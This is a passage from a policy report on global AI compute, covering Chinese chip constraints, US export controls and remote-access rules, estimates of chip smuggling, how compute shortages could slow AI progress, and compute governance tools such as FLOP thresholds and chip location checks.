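The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, and omits China from its chart of planned clusters because so few plans are public. Xie and colleagues' figure of 2.5 GW for China in 2030 is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that China already had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Those chips would have needed about 2.4 GW of IT power if they were as efficient as the H100.

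Where compute is located also differs from who controls it. Five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it abroad, so American companies control more than these shares suggest. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so Chinese developers can use more compute than China has at home.

### China has the power but not the chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the G7 and its partners at each level of the AI industry. It found China ahead in energy, the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides even in AI models.

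Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That was 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity when Epoch AI published the comparison in early November, and Colossus 2 has grown since. Epoch AI judged which buildings were running from details in satellite images, such as the blur of moving fans. To estimate the number of chips, it also used company disclosures and a report that racks in the area were about 76% full.

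Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $43,000 for New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its compute to grow by only 74%.

China also makes few AI chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million this year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

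The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of its chips will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

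SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about logic dies, estimating that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, could produce tens of millions a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. The two analyses are compatible because a logic die is of little use for AI without enough fast memory attached.

Epoch AI also worked out a very favourable case, in which Chinese memory makers expand 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

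### Why more watts don't make up for weaker chips

Plentiful electricity lets Huawei link many inefficient chips into one large system. Its 384-chip CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws 145 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Huawei's system is faster but uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

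The extra electricity is affordable, since power is a small part of a data centre's cost. But a site can use more watts only by installing more chips, and China doesn't have them. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei produces in 2026 would need only about 1.8 GW of IT power. Matching Nvidia's output would take 48 GW and about 39 million Huawei chips. China might be able to supply that much power within a few years, but 39 million chips is 26 times what Huawei makes in a year.

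Using more chips also makes training harder because the chips have to exchange more data. In Huawei's planned systems of 8,192 chips, they can't all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

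### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It applies three kinds of test:

- **Performance.** BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since 2023, BIS has also looked at performance for a given chip area.
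- **Destination.** Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
- **Customer.** A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that face extra restrictions.

The controls apply to many chips made outside the US, because their makers depend on American technology. They also cover chipmaking equipment. Without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

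The rules have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the performance test and extends licensing to more countries, to stop chips reaching China indirectly |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory take effect |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and limits for many countries |
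| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips and formally cancels the Diffusion Rule |

The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export freely to 18 allies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It would have set a national cap for most other countries.

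Relaxing US export controls doesn't guarantee that China will get more compute, because the Chinese government also limits imports. After the US lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted purchases of the chip. The US later allowed exports of the faster H200, but China blocked them at the border to protect its chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

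### The rule on renting chips abroad

After October 2023, Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Chinese technology company Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in South-east Asia.

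Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Chips already installed can also need authorisation if their use changes. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so splitting a job between them doesn't avoid it, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

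A limit of 750 chips is very low for frontier training. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, 750 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026). BIS will consider applications case by case, so how much compute Chinese companies lose depends on how many it approves.

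The legal basis for restricting remote access may not be secure. BIS had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred these rentals.

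### How many chips are smuggled?

More than $3 billion of chips may have reached China illegally through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how customs officials classify goods or assign their origin.

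Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines a count of the chips in indictments and press investigations, scaled up for undetected cases, with a second estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells.

The estimate of how much compute has been smuggled into China depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. At the central estimate, smuggled chips provided a third of China's compute, and their combined capacity was about the same as xAI's. Smuggling therefore weakens the controls substantially but is far from cancelling them.

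### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers are short of chips. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Customers wait up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. An Nvidia B300 system reportedly cost $2.8 million in China, nearly five times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Few buyers would pay that much more if domestic chips were a good substitute.

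The new rule could make the shortage worse. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That could delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. The forecast comes from one anonymous source, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences or suppliers the rule doesn't reach. Moonshot also relies on foreign chips more than most Chinese AI companies, so the effect on Chinese AI as a whole would be smaller.

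The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of American companies' improved ability to block distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have reportedly used this method. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because of the blocking, before the new rule could have had much effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly delays updates to existing models, while losing remote compute would mostly affect the large training runs behind new ones.

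*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that having 16 times as much training compute as China would give American developers a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts this roughly in half, to 6.5 months. If the relationship is steady, each halving of China's training compute adds about three months to the lead, while blocking distillation completely would add about six. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that export controls work much better if developers also protect their models from distillation.

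The success of models such as Kimi K3 is weak evidence that export controls don't matter. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import, so its success doesn't show what developers could do with Chinese chips alone.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Some analysts argue that the controls will backfire by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a large market. Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use compute more efficiently. Z.ai, for example, says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

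Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive. The effect is small so far because developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of the year. The percentage is so large mostly because profits had been very low. The rise shows strong demand, but production depends on memory and chipmaking machines, which US export controls also cover.

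Importing more chips would probably add to China's compute much faster than domestic production can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory.

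Until 2030, the controls will very likely deny China more compute than they encourage it to produce. The argument that they will backfire is stronger for the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines and a large domestic market would help pay for them. But Beijing wants its own chip industry in any case, as its block on H200 imports shows, so ending the controls wouldn't stop it from building one.

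### The Gulf, South-east Asia and Europe as hosts

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to use their cheap energy and oil wealth to build AI capacity, but lists of their compute often include sites that don't exist yet. Voronoi credits the Emirates with 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. This figure must include planned capacity, because it would make each chip more than 120 times as fast as an H100 and is larger than the total for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

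The 2026 war in Iran added to the risk of building in the Gulf. In April, Epoch AI concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the region's oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The lost investment would probably matter more than higher energy prices, because AI companies increasingly depend on outside money. Construction in the US has continued despite the war.

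Data-centre operators in South-east Asia now have to replace some of their best customers, which are Chinese companies. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese companies, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US. Xie and colleagues had projected that AI's electricity use in Malaysia would grow eightfold between 2024 and 2030. Their projection relies on disclosed plans for data centres, some of which may now lack customers.

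Restricting these countries could also push them towards Chinese technology, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned in 2025. That is unlikely to happen on a large scale soon, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. Chinese open-weight models are more likely to spread, since anyone can run them on American chips.

Europe has money, but it starts from a small base and has long waits for power. Xie and colleagues project that AI's electricity use in the UK will grow 28-fold from 2024 to reach 8 TWh in 2030, a sixth of their projection for Texas. The Chinese company Moonshot has looked for clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. A cluster of 8,000 has about 25 times the computing power that the new rule allows without a licence, so European hosts can't rely on Chinese demand.

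### What can countries without large data centres do?

Most countries have no AI data centres. University of Oxford researchers found them in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training advanced models, according to *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine *Bug*.

For these countries, renting is usually the cheapest option. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting 750 H100s for a year costs about $18 million. Running at 40% of full speed, they could do about as much computation in that year as GPT-4's training took. That is far too little to compete with frontier developers, but plenty to adapt an open-weight model to a national language or run it for public services.

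Renting compute leaves a country dependent on foreign companies and laws. The November rule applies to China and other restricted countries, but it shows that the US is willing to control the use of chips as well as their sale. Countries can reduce the risk by using several suppliers, sharing machines with their neighbours as EU members do, and keeping a small cluster at home for sensitive data. That cluster wouldn't make a country fully independent, because it would almost certainly run on American-designed chips.

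## How much would a shortage of compute slow AI progress?

If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year at the start of 2028, the models that developers would otherwise have had by the start of 2030 would arrive roughly one to three years late. AI systems that do research could shorten the delay, but they also need chips, both to run and to test ideas. Researchers disagree mainly about how much these systems could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

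### Three sources of progress

Developers improve their models by training with more compute, by finding better algorithms and data, and by spending more compute on each answer.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Analysts measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the gain at about 3.5-fold a year. They isolated the effect of compute by comparing models that use the same algorithms but differ in size, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms.

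A more direct test gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the open recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

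Those test models used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than a frontier run of 10^26. As Patel and Han point out, much research on model design has served to make very large runs possible, and a small test misses that benefit. The test also leaves out reinforcement learning, so the rate at the frontier is probably higher than 1.9-fold. If compute grows fivefold, it accounts for a little over half of the growth in "effective compute" (training FLOP multiplied by the gains in efficiency) when algorithms improve 3.5-fold, and over 70% when they improve 1.9-fold.

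The effect of longer answers is harder to isolate because developers adopted them at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around that time on three of four measures. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, predict text about equally well, but o1 scores much higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

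Longer answers cost more, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling closer to tenfold a year than the thousandfold some had estimated. That estimate includes the extra tokens reasoning models use. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress hasn't come from spending ever more on each answer. If it had, the cost of each task would be doubling faster than the length of the tasks models can complete.

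### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

A shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress as well as shrink training runs. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new algorithm works without training models with it, and an algorithm that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Improving data also takes experiments, in which researchers train the same model on different datasets and compare the results.

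The size of that effect depends on whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of ways to test their ideas. A standard formula gives research effort F from compute K and labour L, here with equal weight on each:

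F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. With compute fixed, adding human or AI researchers multiplies research effort as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The strength of this response gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

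Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

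The two results have opposite implications for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do research improve their own algorithms, so that the same chips can run more of them, and the cycle repeats. With σ above 1, this could happen on a fixed stock of chips, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, it would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

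Their data can't settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That means assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which undermines the −0.10 estimate in particular. But the idea behind that estimate is sensible, because research on larger models tends to need larger experiments. AI systems doing research could make compute less of a limit if they were better than people at predicting a large model's behaviour from small tests.

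Small experiments can produce large gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model on fixed hardware as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry from March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. METR's figures imply that the same gain would have cost roughly $3,750 in human labour. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may be out of date.

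AI systems that do research also use compute. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI replaces human research labour. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would slow progress.

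### What happened at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence from inside a frontier developer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

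The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here.

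METR tentatively attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. It had ruled out training compute as the cause, but not compute for experiments, and Anthropic's spending on R&D compute had grown about fivefold in a year. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Once the growth in R&D compute is included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. By the same formula, doubling the pace of software progress with no extra compute would take 3.5 times as much research labour.

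Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Tadepalli's formula, 12 times the labour with fixed compute would produce 3.9 times the progress, about twice the speed-up METR measured. The gap may arise because compute limits research more than the formula implies. But exaggeration and delay could explain it just as well, because the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and the newest model had not had time to affect a full year's progress.

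Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A chip shortage would be one of the main reasons it might not compound. We can't tell from Anthropic's experience how much a shortage would slow progress, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly the whole time.

### A slowdown from 2028

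The leading developers' compute may grow more slowly once they use most of the world's AI chips. If the growth of training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year at the start of 2028, compute would grow 4-fold instead of 25-fold over the next two years. The largest training run at the start of 2030 would then be 6.25 times smaller than without the slowdown. The same calculation applies if a deliberate pause causes the slowdown.

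How much progress this costs depends on what happens to algorithms, which start out improving 3.5-fold a year:

| Training compute | Algorithms | Growth in effective compute, 2028 to 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 306-fold | None |
| 2-fold a year | Still 3.5-fold | 49-fold | 11 months |
| 2-fold a year | Slow in proportion to compute, to 1.7-fold | 12-fold | 2 years 8 months |
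| 2-fold a year | AI speeds them up to 8.75-fold | 306-fold | None |

The delay is the extra time developers need after the start of 2030 to reach 306-fold growth. To avoid any delay, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress to about 1.7 times its previous rate, even as experiments became scarcer. That seems possible given the speed-up at Anthropic, but relying on it would be risky.

The case in which algorithms slow in proportion comes from the model of Whitfill and colleagues. They assume that the rate of algorithmic progress depends only on the existing algorithms A and the compute used for experiments E:

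dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Over time, algorithms come to improve at λ/β times the rate at which compute for experiments grows. If the growth rate of that compute halves, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. A fall from fivefold to twofold growth cuts the growth rate by slightly more than half, because ln 2 ÷ ln 5 is 0.43.

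Whitfill and colleagues applied this to METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Under OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

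As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the part of the theory about training compute. But the forecast depends just as much on the assumption that extra research labour can't replace experiments, which is one side of the substitution debate. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the forecast was made. The delays of four and seven years are therefore best read as what could happen if compute is the main limit on research.

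### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, is a rare record of how the company's models improved before reinforcement learning. It gives their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

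*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but not that progress now depends less on compute. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed to the design of its most recent models.

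gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute within a few months. The record fits this account. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes, even though OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If gw is right, much of the jump was catching up, and the new pace won't last unless compute or research keeps accelerating.

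The measurement has problems too. The test set is small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may have affected the comparison. A loss that falls seven times as fast also doesn't mean that capability rises seven times as fast. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower capability score (137 against 149), because the loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning.

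*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The largest Claude models may be exceptions, since an outside estimate for Mythos is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even so, Anthropic evidently improved many of its models without record-breaking training runs. A shortage that limited only the largest runs might therefore slow progress less than one that also reduced experiments.

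### The best models and their spread through the economy

Compute for training and experiments limits how capable the best model is, while inference capacity limits how many people can use it, so capability and use can grow at different rates. If a million workers each used $600 of inference a day, as the median OpenAI researcher does, it would cost $150 billion over 250 working days. That is more than the AI industry's annual revenue as estimated in spring 2026.

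If the price of a given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, then a year later the same work would cost $15 billion. A task that AI can do now, but at 100 times the price users can afford, would become affordable in two years. A chip shortage would slow that decline, because part of it comes from cheaper computing and because shortages raise the price of renting chips, as they did in 2026. But more efficient models would still let each chip do more of the work that AI can already do, so the use of existing abilities would probably keep spreading.

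A shortage would make the newest and most expensive models harder to get. Developers choose how to divide a limited supply of compute, and in early 2026 Anthropic kept most of its compute for R&D and internal use while turning away customer demand. If developers keep making that choice, a shortage will affect customers before it affects research, and the capability gap between the best models and those most people can afford to use will widen.

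## Does scarce compute give governments a hold over AI?

Scarce compute gives a few governments, above all the United States, a strong hold over who can build the largest AI systems. Governments have much less control over what companies do with the chips they already have. Apart from export controls, existing laws make little use of this hold.

Researchers call the idea of regulating AI through its chips "compute governance". The standard account is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a published algorithm or a stolen model spreads at almost no cost, while a chip can only be in one place and do one job at a time. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent:

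- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, which are hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever has the chips can stop others from using them.
- **Quantifiability.** Chips and the work they do can be counted.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** Very few companies can design and make advanced chips.

### The four properties in 2026

The largest AI sites are now easy to spot from space because they have more than a gigawatt of power capacity, whereas an AI supercomputer drew dozens of megawatts when Sastry and colleagues wrote. But Epoch AI's list of known sites covers only about half of the world's AI compute, and a training run can reach a legal threshold at a site that doesn't stand out. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in US state laws, would take about 14,500 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of full speed. These need roughly 25 MW, no more than many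 ordinary data centres. Satellite images also can't show whether a building is training a model or serving customers.

Cutting a company off from chips works better during a shortage, because the company can't quickly replace them. Export controls have left Chinese developers short of compute, although smuggled chips and compute rented abroad have weakened the effect.

Companies can count their own chips exactly, but outsiders have to estimate. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is about twice the low end. A government that wants better figures has to make companies report them.

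The supply chain is as concentrated as it was in 2024. It depends on TSMC, the three big memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. This gives leverage to the countries where those companies operate, and to the US, whose technology they use. Most other governments lack this leverage. The EU relies instead on its large market, because developers have to follow its rules to enter it.

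### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, while full testing has to wait until afterwards.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

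California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get approval before training.

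Training runs are quickly outgrowing both thresholds. When EU negotiators agreed on theirs in December 2023, GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was one of the few models above it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 such models. A frontier run in early 2026 used an estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 130 times the EU threshold and 13 times the American one. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be about 20,000 times the EU threshold and 2,000 times the American one by the end of 2029.

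Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold difficult to use. Falling costs are one reason for the growth. At October's price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $95 million. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, the same run will cost about $19 million in late 2030, which many start-ups could afford.

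Thresholds can also miss capable models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. If his figure includes all the training that California's law counts, those models are not "frontier models" under that law. Yet some are probably more capable than Grok 4, whose training compute is well above the threshold. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has trained any model above the threshold.

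Legislators expected some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold or add individual models below it, and California requires officials to recommend updates every year. But raising a threshold in step with the largest runs would exempt older models without making them safer. A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safety improvements, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He has not proposed specific values.

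### Reporting by cloud providers

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. They could therefore report any customer who uses enough compute to train a large model, including developers that own no chips.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order by Joe Biden, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives suppliers a new reason to check who owns their customers, but it is meant to limit Chinese companies' access, not to monitor training in general.

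Sastry and colleagues also suggest making access to compute conditional. For example, a customer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results first. They would leave the decision to regulators, because cloud companies make money by granting access.

### Checking where chips are

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at a known speed, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Beijing could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, since the round trip of about 9,000 km takes at least 45 milliseconds.

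The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. These checks can expose a smuggled chip but not a legal one that a banned customer rents remotely. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports this bill and two others on chips.

Governments could also enforce rules through the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that stop working or slow down unless a regulator renews a digital licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody can combine them into a huge cluster. Both ideas need more research, and a remote off switch would be a serious security risk because hackers or a misaligned AI system could also use it.

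### Licensing sites and giving governments priority

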